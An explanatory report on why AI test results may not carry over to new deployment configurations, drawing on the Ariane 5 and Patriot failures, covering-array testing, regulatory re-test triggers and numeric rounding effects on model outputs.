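# Deployment checklists for AI systems run in configurations they were not tested in

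## What a passed test shows, and what counts as a new configuration

A deployment checklist is a fixed list of checks that an organisation must complete before it puts a system into use. For an AI system, many of those checks rely on earlier tests, run on particular machines with particular settings and instructions. Organisations often then run the same model in a different configuration, such as on cheaper hardware, with new instructions, with access to company files, or for members of the public whom the tests did not cover. Whoever signs the checklist has to decide whether the earlier results still apply. This problem predates language models, and a well-documented case comes from rocketry.

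### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off its path about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which the project had carried over almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. This system measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the figures to the main computer, which steers the nozzles.

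The unit's software contained a function that aligned its sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for some 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need this, but the project kept the function so that the two rockets would share software.

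Ariane 5 also built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. One variable in the alignment function depended on that velocity, and the software converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the variable exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an error. The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

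The supplier had tested the unit rigorously against environmental stresses, beyond what the project expected on Ariane 5. Engineers had also looked for variables that could overflow. They found seven, protected four, and left three unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin would keep them in range. For the variable that failed, this reasoning was correct on Ariane 4, whose flight path could not push it past the limit. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so no procedure called for a test with it, and nobody ran one. In the full-system simulations, engineers replaced the unit with a software stand-in, partly because they regarded the real one as already qualified. The Board found "a definite risk" in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. It also concluded that a ground test with simulated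 Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the fault.

### The parts of a configuration

A model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from many learned numbers, called weights. Its configuration is everything that shapes what it does, including the weights but not the task input. A pre-release test is any test run before the system goes into use. The tested configuration is the one the testers used to get their results, and the planned configuration is the one the organisation plans to use.

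| Part of the configuration | What it is | A plain example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | The supplier retrains the model and keeps the product name |
| Number format | The precision with which the computer stores and multiplies those numbers | 4-bit numbers replace 16-bit ones to save memory |
| Hardware | The chips that do the arithmetic | The operator moves to another maker's chips |
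| Serving software | The programs that load a model, batch requests and return its output | An engineer installs a new version |
| Settings | Mainly decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token (a word or piece of one) | Someone raises the temperature from 0 to 0.8 |
| Prompts | Mainly the system prompt, the standing instructions before the user's input | A company adds "answer in under 50 words" |
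| Scaffold | The program around the model that splits up tasks, calls tools and feeds results back | A developer adds a step in which the model revises its own draft |
| Tools | Functions that the model can call | The assistant gains web search |
| Permissions | What those tools may read or alter | Read access to a database becomes write access |
| Safeguards | Technical measures against harmful requests and outputs | The testers had a filter off; the product has it on |
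| Surroundings | The site, the people and the connected equipment | A hospital system moves to a second hospital |

Evaluators already consider much of this list worth recording. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to document the sampling settings, how much reasoning the model may do, which company serves the model and whether safeguards were on. The network, whose ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, warns that different providers may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities".

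The list should also cover the people who use the system. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines an Ontario law firm that wants to use an AI product to draft research memos. He says the firm has to evaluate a frozen configuration: the model build, the index of the legal database, the retrieval settings, the system prompt, the drafting template, a component that checks citations, and the written instruction that tells lawyers how to review each draft. If the firm shortens that instruction, more errors may survive into finished memos even though the software has not changed.

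Taken strictly, the definition makes almost every deployment a new configuration, because someone will have patched something after the test. This is true whether or not the patch matters.

### The inference behind a checklist

When a checklist relies on an earlier test, the person who signs it reasons in three steps:

1. The system passed in configuration A.
2. Configuration B does not differ from A in any way that matters.
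3. So the system will pass in configuration B.

The test is evidence for only the first line. The line about B, called the sameness premise here, needs separate support.

The statistics of testing make the gap easy to see. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write a model's measured error on a test of $n$ items as an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

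Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the right answer, $f(x_i)$ the system's answer, and $\ell$ the penalty for the difference. The average estimates the error on further inputs of the same kind if the items are independent of the model (it did not train on them, for instance), are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. More items make the estimate more precise. When a system gets 95% of items right, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 items and about 0.2 with 10,000.

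For a system with prompts and tools, though, $f$ has to stand for the whole configuration that produced the answers. If the number format or the scaffold changes, the answers come from a different function, $g$, and a larger test of $f$ puts no bound on the error of $g$. Even a very large and careful pre-release test can therefore make people more confident in the sameness premise without adding any evidence for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general rule that a measurement yields a substantial conclusion only in combination with added assumptions, which need evidence of their own.

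Reynolds reaches a similar conclusion using a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined before a certain date is green, but it is also "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before that date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colors for an emerald first examined after that date. Ariane is a practical example. "The alignment software works" and "the alignment software works while horizontal velocity builds up slowly" both fitted every Ariane 4 flight. A single simulation with the Ariane 5 trajectory would have distinguished between them, but another hundred Ariane 4 flights would not have.

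To support the sameness premise, Reynolds, who writes about joining separate studies into one argument, requires that the operating conditions match or that someone show the difference to be "harmless for the target claim". One way to show that is to vary the suspect feature and see whether the result changes. Another is to understand the mechanism well enough to explain why the difference cannot affect the outcome. The Ariane engineers tried to do this for their three unprotected variables, but without the trajectory data they needed. Testing directly in B makes the sameness premise unnecessary, and Reynolds thinks it is often the better choice. But it requires a new round of testing, so organisations write rules on when a change calls for one.

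Whether a difference between two configurations matters depends on the claim, so a test can be informative even though no two runs share every circumstance. A cap on the length of answers, for example, may not affect a claim about refusing dangerous requests but may invalidate one about the completeness of medical advice. Claims should therefore be limited to the configurations for which there is evidence, and several recent papers recommend some version of this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that researchers publish a scope-of-claim statement naming the deployed configurations that their evidence supports. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) advises evaluators to treat the combination of model, prompt and scaffold as the thing under test, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*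 (2026) recommends reading a single trial as information about "a specific configuration". Thirty years earlier, the Ariane board similarly wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operational restrictions, which it thought would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory.

### New inputs and new systems

When a system receives new inputs, the $x_i$ in the formula above change but $f$ stays the same. A new configuration changes the system that handles the inputs, so it replaces $f$.

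An AI system can perform worse on new inputs even when they look like the old ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment on ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, in which researchers collected new images by closely following the original procedure. Established classifiers, unchanged, did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, although the better models stayed ahead of the worse ones. The researchers attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets were put together. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists broader causes of such shifts in data, including demographic change and new ways of measuring.

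The distinction matters because different checks catch the two kinds of change. A monitor that compares incoming requests with the test data will detect a new group of users, but not a swap of the serving software, because the requests look the same. Replaying last month's requests through the new configuration will detect the effects of the software swap but miss the new users.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that inputs and surroundings are harder to separate with chatbots and agents, because what a user types next may depend on the model's last answer, the interface and the workflow. If a company rewrites its system prompt so that the model asks a clarifying question first, the second message in every conversation may be of a kind the testers never saw, and a replay of old conversations will not contain it. The Ariane unit was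 also a mixed case, because its software stayed the same but its inputs changed when the rocket around it did. An engineer could have recorded that as a change in inputs or in surroundings, as long as someone then tested with it.

### What typical checklists ask

Machine learning checklists developed around systems that predict something from structured data, such as whether a user will click on an advertisement. *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and colleagues, lists 28 tests drawn from experience at Google, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with 7, 7, 7 and 1 scores 1. A score above 5 counts as exceptional. The researchers surveyed several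 dozen teams and found no test that more than 80 percent had implemented.

Most of the 28 items concern the data and the model, but a few concern the configuration in which the model runs. One requires that teams be notified when a system they depend on changes. Another requires a canary release, in which a new model first handles a small share of traffic. This catches, among other problems, a model that needs an operation the older serving software lacks. A third compares the input values computed by the training code with those computed by the serving code. These should be identical but often are not, because engineers write the training code for flexibility and the serving code for speed. Breck and colleagues call this comparison "perhaps the most important and least implemented test". Awarding a full point for automating a test also helps, because an automated test runs again after a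 change, but it helps only if the test runs in the configuration that serves users.

Google's current teaching material keeps much of this. The deployment-testing unit of its online course *Production ML systems* teaches students to validate the input data, its processing, the quality of each new model version and the serving infrastructure, and to test that the components work together. A new version must perform acceptably compared with the previous one and meet a fixed quality threshold. If live data drifts away from the validation data, the team should update the validation data and check the threshold again, which deals with new inputs. Only the infrastructure item names a configuration, a sandboxed copy of the server in which the team tries the model before release. This test confirms that the server has the operations the model needs, but a model can pass it and still give different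 answers on that server than it gave elsewhere.

Microsoft's *ML model production checklist* has eleven questions, covering the baseline, the metrics, benchmarking, whether correct answers will be obtainable in production, the distribution of the data sets, limits on cost and speed, integration with other systems, three kinds of monitoring, and ethics. None of them asks the team to state which configuration produced the benchmark results, so a team could answer all eleven truthfully using results from one configuration and then release another. Microsoft does list differences in data preparation among the reasons a model may do worse in production than in training, and the integration question prompts teams to consider whether a human is in the loop and what happens on failure.

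OpenAI's *Deployment checklist*, for developers who build on its models, links testing to changes in settings. It tells those migrating to GPT-6 to preserve their current reasoning effort where they can, and to run representative evaluations before they change prompts or add capabilities. It recommends comparing task success, speed, token use and cost. Developers who use reasoning also have to remove temperature and top-p (a setting that restricts the choice to the likeliest tokens) from their requests, so a team that fixed the temperature in its earlier tests cannot reproduce that configuration exactly after migrating.

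Testers have only recently made a habit of recording configurations. The US standards agency NIST wrote in its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". By July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was asking evaluators to keep the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings with the logs of each test. A deployer who receives this record knows which configuration was tested, but neither Google's unit nor Microsoft's eleven questions includes a line for recording the same details of the planned configuration.

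## Comparing the planned configuration with the tested one and deciding what to test again

The person who signs a deployment checklist often had no part in the tests. They need a record of the tested configuration that they can compare with the planned one line by line, perhaps months later. Testers have to write that record when they run the tests, because much of the information is hard to recover afterwards.

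### Recording a configuration

The record should start with the exact build of the model and the version numbers of the serving software and the scaffold, because a product name is too vague. The simplest way to record a prompt is to keep its text. A team can also store a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if even one character of the file changes.

Many settings have defaults, so the tester should record the value in force on the day of the test, even if the developer didn't set one. A developer who leaves the temperature blank gets the supplier's default, which may change the next month. An entry that reads "temperature: not set" describes the developer's file accurately but leaves the temperature used in the test unknown.

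The record should also list the model's network access and every tool it could call, including those it never used, with what each tool could read or alter. In a 2026 opinion column for SC Media, a cybersecurity commentator argues that evaluators should give customers a dated record of every run, covering the version of the test environment, the range of targets, the configuration of the model and its safeguards, and the "effective network-access policy". "Effective" matters because several evaluators learned in 2026 that environments they had believed closed could reach the internet.

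The column gives a second use for such records. If an evaluator discovers a fault in its test environment three months after a test, a customer will want to know whether its tests ran in the faulty version. Without records, this can be hard to answer because logs expire, one team runs the tests while another maintains the environment, and somebody changes a setting without noting which jobs picked it up. The columnist offers no figures on how often this happens, but keeping records takes little effort if the evaluator starts before the test.

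Safeguards need their own line in the comparison because testers often switch them off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, describes dangerous-capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffold. OpenAI does this to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Without the line about safeguards, a reader could mistake the result for a description of the product.

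The last item is how long the system runs without a restart and what builds up during that time, such as conversation history or files an agent has created. Testers can easily overlook this because a system can run longer without anyone changing anything.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office, in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours.

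The Army originally planned to use the Patriot in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move each battery every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the Army used the Patriot against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 miles per hour, and generally put batteries in permanent positions, where they ran for longer.

When the Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and examined only that region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted this count to a number with a fractional part, using registers that held only 24 bits.

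The trouble is that one tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form. The General Accounting Office does not state the error per tick of the clock, but its figures fit a tenth that the computer cut off after 23 binary places. Since $0.1 \times 2^{23} = 838{,}860.8$, the computer would keep 838,860 and lose the remaining 0.8 of a unit in the last place:

$$\frac{0.8}{2^{23}} \approx 0.0000000954 \text{ seconds per tick}$$

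A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error is

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

The General Accounting Office gives these values for the drift:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
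| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the office gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second). At that lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large.

The Army had a warning two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when its Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. Officials said the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach that limit after $8 \times 50/20 = 20$ hours. The Army did not use the data to calculate this. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

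The corrected software was released on 16 February but didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

The Army also had little data of its own on how its batteries performed. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, so the warning came from Israel.

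On this evidence, running time counts as part of a configuration, because the same battery with the same software behaved differently after 8 hours and after 100. For an AI system, the equivalent may be something other than time, such as whether a conversation has exceeded the model's memory, but anyone comparing two configurations still needs it recorded.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a housing association has an assistant built on a language model that reads tenants' repair requests, looks up the tenancy and drafts a reply. The association tested it in March and wants to put it into use in June. Since then, staff have asked for the assistant to book contractors as well, and the finance department has found a cheaper machine to run it on.

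| Item | Tested in March | Planned for June | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model build | Build of 3 February | The same | Keep the results |
| Number format | 16-bit | 4-bit, to fit the cheaper machine | Test again |
| Serving software | Version 2.3 | Version 2.3 | Keep the results |
| Temperature | 0 | Not set; the default is 1 | Set it to 0 |
| System prompt | Hash begins a41f | Hash begins a41f | Keep the results |
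| Tools | Tenancy lookup | Tenancy lookup and contractor booking | Test again |
| Permissions | Read tenancy records | Read tenancy records, write to the booking calendar | Test again |
| Network access | None; a tester tried to connect and failed | The contractors' booking site only | Confirm the limit, then test again |
| Safeguards | Content filter off | Content filter on | Test for wrongly blocked requests |
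| Longest run before a restart | 30 minutes | 8 hours | Test for longer than 8 hours |
| Human review | Staff read every draft | Staff read every draft | Keep the results |

The temperature is the easiest difference to deal with. Nobody wanted a different value, so the team sets it back to the tested one and has nothing to test again. Teams can save work by looking for such differences before planning any tests.

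In March the assistant produced few abusive replies even without a content filter, and adding one is unlikely to increase them, so that result can probably stand. But the filter may also block legitimate requests, such as a tenant's description of a neighbour's threats, and the March tests provide no evidence about that. A team therefore has to compare configurations with a particular claim in mind, as Reynolds recommends, and record which claim each decision concerns.

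The table covers each item separately, but the assistant will run with all the changes at once. The 4-bit copy may draft replies well, and the 16-bit original may use the booking tool correctly, yet the 4-bit copy may send the tool a badly formed date. Since the association plans to use only one configuration, it should finish by testing that configuration as a whole. The individual tests are still worth running because they help the team find the cause if the combined test goes badly.

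### Why nobody can test every combination

That solution is not open to a company that sells the same assistant to many landlords and lets each one choose its options. If the product has eight components with three options each, the number of possible configurations is

$$3^8 = 6{,}561$$

At one configuration a night, testing them all would take about 18 years. A component added later would triple the number.

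Engineers who test ordinary software face the same problem, and one of their methods is pairwise testing. Rather than try every full combination, they choose a small set of runs in which every option of each component appears at least once with every option of each other component. Mathematicians call the list of runs a covering array. With four components and three options each, there are 81 full combinations, but nine runs cover all the pairs:

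| Run | Number format | Tools | Language | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-bit | Lookup | English | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 16-bit | Booking | Polish | 2 hours |
| 3 | 16-bit | Both | Arabic | 8 hours |
| 4 | 8-bit | Lookup | Polish | 8 hours |
| 5 | 8-bit | Booking | Arabic | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 8-bit | Both | English | 2 hours |
| 7 | 4-bit | Lookup | Arabic | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4-bit | Booking | English | 8 hours |
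| 9 | 4-bit | Both | Polish | 30 minutes |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of their options. If the 4-bit copy fails whenever it has the booking tool, run 8 will expose the fault, and if the booking tool fails only in Polish, run 2 will expose that.

With eight components the array has to be larger, but the saving is also larger. There are 28 pairs of components and nine combinations of options for each pair, which makes 252 combinations to cover. *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2019) lists the smallest number of runs needed to cover them. It also gives figures for covering every combination of three, four or more components. Where it gives a range, mathematicians have built an array of the larger size and proved that none can be smaller than the lower figure.

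| Every combination of options for any ... | Runs needed for eight components with three options each |
|---|---|
| 2 components | 13 |
| 3 components | 36 to 42 |
| 4 components | 108 to 141 |
| 5 components | 297 to 432 |
| 6 components | 891 to 1,152 |
| 7 components | 2,187 |
| 8 components | 6,561 |

Whether 13 runs can sensibly replace 6,561 depends on how many components it takes to cause a fault. The US standards agency NIST studied this between 1999 and 2004, partly with 15 years of recall data on medical devices. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012), Kuhn, who worked on the studies, describes a failure that occurred only when a user had set the altitude adjustment to 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Tests of either setting alone could miss this fault, but tests of all pairs would find it if they included such values.

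NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reports the agency's finding that two interacting variables accounted for 70 to 95 percent of failures, and six or fewer for practically all of them. According to NIST (2016), neither its own researchers nor others had by then found a failure that involved more than six. The agency therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when a team wants strong assurance. For the product with eight components, that means between 108 and 1,152 runs, so the more cautious version of the method may still be impractical.

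The evidence's main author, Kuhn, described the data on an earlier NIST page as "certainly not conclusive". The page covered six studies, in which the largest number of interacting factors ranged from four to six. In one study, the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Kuhn says in *Our Research Program* that later work extended the finding to thousands of failure reports.

### What pairwise testing misses

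Pairwise testing can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. Eight components with three options each form 56 groups of three components, and each group has 27 combinations of options, for 1,512 in all. Thirteen runs can include at most $13 \times 56 = 728$ of these, which is less than half, and whether they include the one that triggers a particular fault is a matter of chance.

A fault can also depend on a value that nobody listed. In an interview with LogiGear Magazine, D. Richard Kuhn called the selection of test values critical unless a variable has only a small set of distinct values. A tester can list the few number formats a product supports, but has to choose a handful of running times because running time can take any value. If the Army had tested the Patriot at 1, 4 and 8 hours, even combining those times with every other option would not have shown the system losing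 a Scud, because that took about 20 hours. The Army might have noticed the 20 percent shift at 8 hours, but only if it had measured the size of the error as well as whether the system passed.

Language models raise two further difficulties. The first is that a conventional software test usually passes or fails, whereas a model makes mistakes at some rate. Suppose a pair of options doubles the share of wrong answers from 2 to 4 percent. With 100 requests per run, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points at the lower rate, so the team would probably not notice the increase. With 1,000 requests per run, the standard error is about 0.4 points and the difference becomes visible, but someone must then mark 13,000 answers from the 13 runs. The second difficulty is that software testing normally requires a known correct output for each test, and there may be no single correct reply to a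 tenant with a leaking roof.

Second, the NIST studies concern conventional software. A programmer might write a line that applies only when the altitude is zero and the flow is low, and such lines tend to have few conditions. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which contain no such lines, and a long prompt, a low-precision number format and an unusual language might each contribute a little to a failure that none of them would cause alone. The limit of six factors may hold for the scaffold and the serving software, which are conventional, but it is only a guess for the model itself.

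Pairwise testing is still a good choice when a team can do only a few runs. It is better than changing one component at a time from a fixed starting point, which leaves most pairs untried. The team should add by hand the configurations that most customers will use and those in which a failure would be worst, since pairwise testing gives no special weight to either.

### Re-test triggers in law and in company frameworks

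Even with an efficient set of runs, someone has to decide when to test again. If the team leaves this decision until release day, it will be under pressure to call the change small. Regulators and developers therefore write re-test triggers, rules that state in advance which changes require new tests. These rules define a change in quite different ways.

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification." High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical care, and the assessment establishes whether they meet the Act's requirements. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. If another company, such as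 a customer, makes the modification, that company takes on the provider's duties. The compliance condition is awkward to apply because the requirements include accuracy and robustness, and a company may need to test the changed system before it knows whether either has suffered.

The EU has a separate code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, under which developers document each model's risks in a Model Report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example by further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, or a serious incident. Every six months, it will also decide whether the reports for its most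 capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the terms of the code.

OpenAI also describes "light touch evaluations", which are limited tests to decide whether more testing is needed when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. These partly address the problem with the AI Act's definition, because a limited test can show whether a more extensive one is needed, but OpenAI says only that it "may" run them.

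The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May keeps the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do. Another example is a significant change in deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or adding "significant new features", if the change leaves earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

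Another example covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones) that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI can detect such increases only by measuring them, so this trigger works only if the company already runs some tests on its incremental updates.

The Preparedness Framework is also changing. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting it. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a rule that requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards each time the model moves to a new stage, from research to use by employees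 and then to release outside the company.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, tied reassessment partly to growth in the computing power behind a model and partly to the months of fine-tuning since the last full assessment. With a rule like this, nobody needs to judge whether a change is significant. But the rule can miss an increase in risk, because a new tool can make a model more dangerous without any further training.

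Weapons and medical devices were being re-tested before language models existed, and both fields have US rules for changed systems. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires the department to verify and test a system again after any change that follows its initial operational testing, to make sure that safety features have not degraded. The department uses regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can avoid some of these submissions by describing future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device.

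### A new tool, a quantized copy and a longer run

The three main changes in the housing association's plan show the differences most clearly. A quantized copy of a model stores its weights in a less precise number format. Most of these rules would not cover the association's assistant, so each row of the table assumes a system of the kind the rule covers.

| Rule | New tool | Quantized copy | Longer permitted run |
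|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it was unplanned and affects compliance, or changes the intended purpose | Only if it was unplanned and affects compliance | Only if it was unplanned and affects compliance |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Yes, if the integration materially increases risk | Probably not, unless capabilities change materially | Possibly, as a change of use that increases risk |
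| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, if it is a significant new feature and the old reports no longer apply | Ordinarily not, if the original was below the High threshold | Possibly, as a change in deployment conditions |
| FDA | New submission if safety or effectiveness could suffer significantly, unless a plan covers the tool | The same, and a plan could readily cover it | The same, if the manufacturer changes the device or its instructions |
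| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since nobody has altered the system |

The new tool is the easiest case, because a developer has to build it and most of the rules have wording that can cover it. It is still unclear how large a feature has to be to count as significant, so two careful people could disagree about whether a booking calendar does.

OpenAI says in a footnote that if the original model did not cross the High threshold, a copy that OpenAI has quantized, distilled or fine-tuned will ordinarily need no further safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". This is reasonable for the framework's purpose, since quantization is unlikely to make a model better at designing weapons. But the exemption considers only increases in capability, and a housing association would worry that the copy reads addresses less accurately or no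 longer refuses requests that the original refused. The exemption also does not cover copies of models that did cross the threshold.

None of OpenAI's listed examples concerns the length of a run. The company does study long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. But how long a customer may leave the model running is a property of the configuration, not the model, and a customer could raise it from half an hour to eight hours without new weights, tools or features. A reviewer could call this a significant change in deployment conditions, but somebody would first have to tell the reviewer about it.

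A rule about modifications to the system would also have failed to cover the dangerous change in the Patriot's case. It would have applied to the six software changes that the Army made during the conflict, but the dangerous change occurred because the crew left the battery on. An organisation that writes its own triggers should therefore refer to the configuration record rather than to modifications. If any line in the planned configuration differs from the tested one, somebody has to give a reason for keeping the old results.

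### The objection to strict triggers

One objection to such a rule is that every update would need a new approval. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it releases improved models more often than ever and wants automated tests that can keep up. A supplier that patches its serving software weekly cannot repeat months of expert testing each time. Delay can also be dangerous. Because of wartime transport, the Army took ten days after release to get the corrected Patriot software to Dhahran, and a long approval procedure would have added to that. People who expect a slow review may also describe their changes as minor, or release several at once, which makes any fault harder to trace.

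Developers can settle much of what to test again in advance by writing a change plan. The FDA expects a manufacturer's plan to describe the modifications it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer then needs no new submission for a change within the plan if the tests succeed. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment.

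The housing association could do the same on a small scale. In March, the board could agree to let the technical team move to an 8-bit or 4-bit copy without asking it again, provided that the team first runs 5,000 stored requests through the copy and the share of replies that cite the wrong tenancy stays within one percentage point of the March figure. Otherwise, the team keeps the 16-bit version. The board would make this decision once, before anyone has bought the cheaper machine and wants a particular result.

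This kind of plan can fail if each version has to match only the one before it. Ten updates that each raise the error rate by half a percentage point would all pass, but the final error rate would be five points higher than in the version the association tested. Every comparison should therefore be with the March results. OpenAI's six-monthly check captures the total effect of small changes because it looks for changes in capabilities since the company last updated the report.

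A plan also covers only the changes that its writers foresee, and in early 1991 the Army's officials did not expect anyone to run a Patriot for 100 hours. An organisation can allow for this by including limits in the plan as well as permissions. The housing association's assistant, for example, would restart every 30 minutes until somebody had tested it for longer. With a limit of 8 hours, the crew at Dhahran would have had to restart the system three times a day, which would have taken 60 to 90 seconds each time.

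## Checking a change of hardware, number format or serving software

When the housing association moves its assistant to a cheaper machine, some of the old test results may no longer hold, even though the system prompt and the tenants' requests stay the same. A model's answers also depend on how the machine rounds numbers and how the serving software prepares each request. The team's checks have to distinguish rounding differences, which can reword many answers without making them worse on average, from faults in the serving software, which can do real damage while most answers still look normal.

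### How rounding changes a token

To choose the next token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. At a temperature of 0, the serving software takes the token with the highest score, a method known as greedy decoding. In exact arithmetic, the same weights and prompt would then always produce the same text, but chips round their results, so the text can differ.

Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only seven binary places for the fraction. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Suppose the two leading tokens have exact scores of 17.27 and 17.30:

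| Format | Step size between 16 and 32 | First token | Second token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.125 | 17.25 | 17.25 | Tie |
| fp16 (16 bits, ten places) | 0.015625 | 17.265625 | 17.296875 | Second token |
| fp32 (32 bits, 23 places) | about 0.000002 | 17.27 | 17.30 | Second token |

When two tokens have the same top score in bf16, the software breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If the other token has the higher score in fp32, the two formats produce different tokens. The rest of the text can then differ too, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

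Ties between the two leading tokens are common enough to matter. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 maths problems in bf16 and fp16. The outputs differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens had exactly equal bf16 scores at the point the researchers measured. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49 to 100 percent of prompts produced different text.

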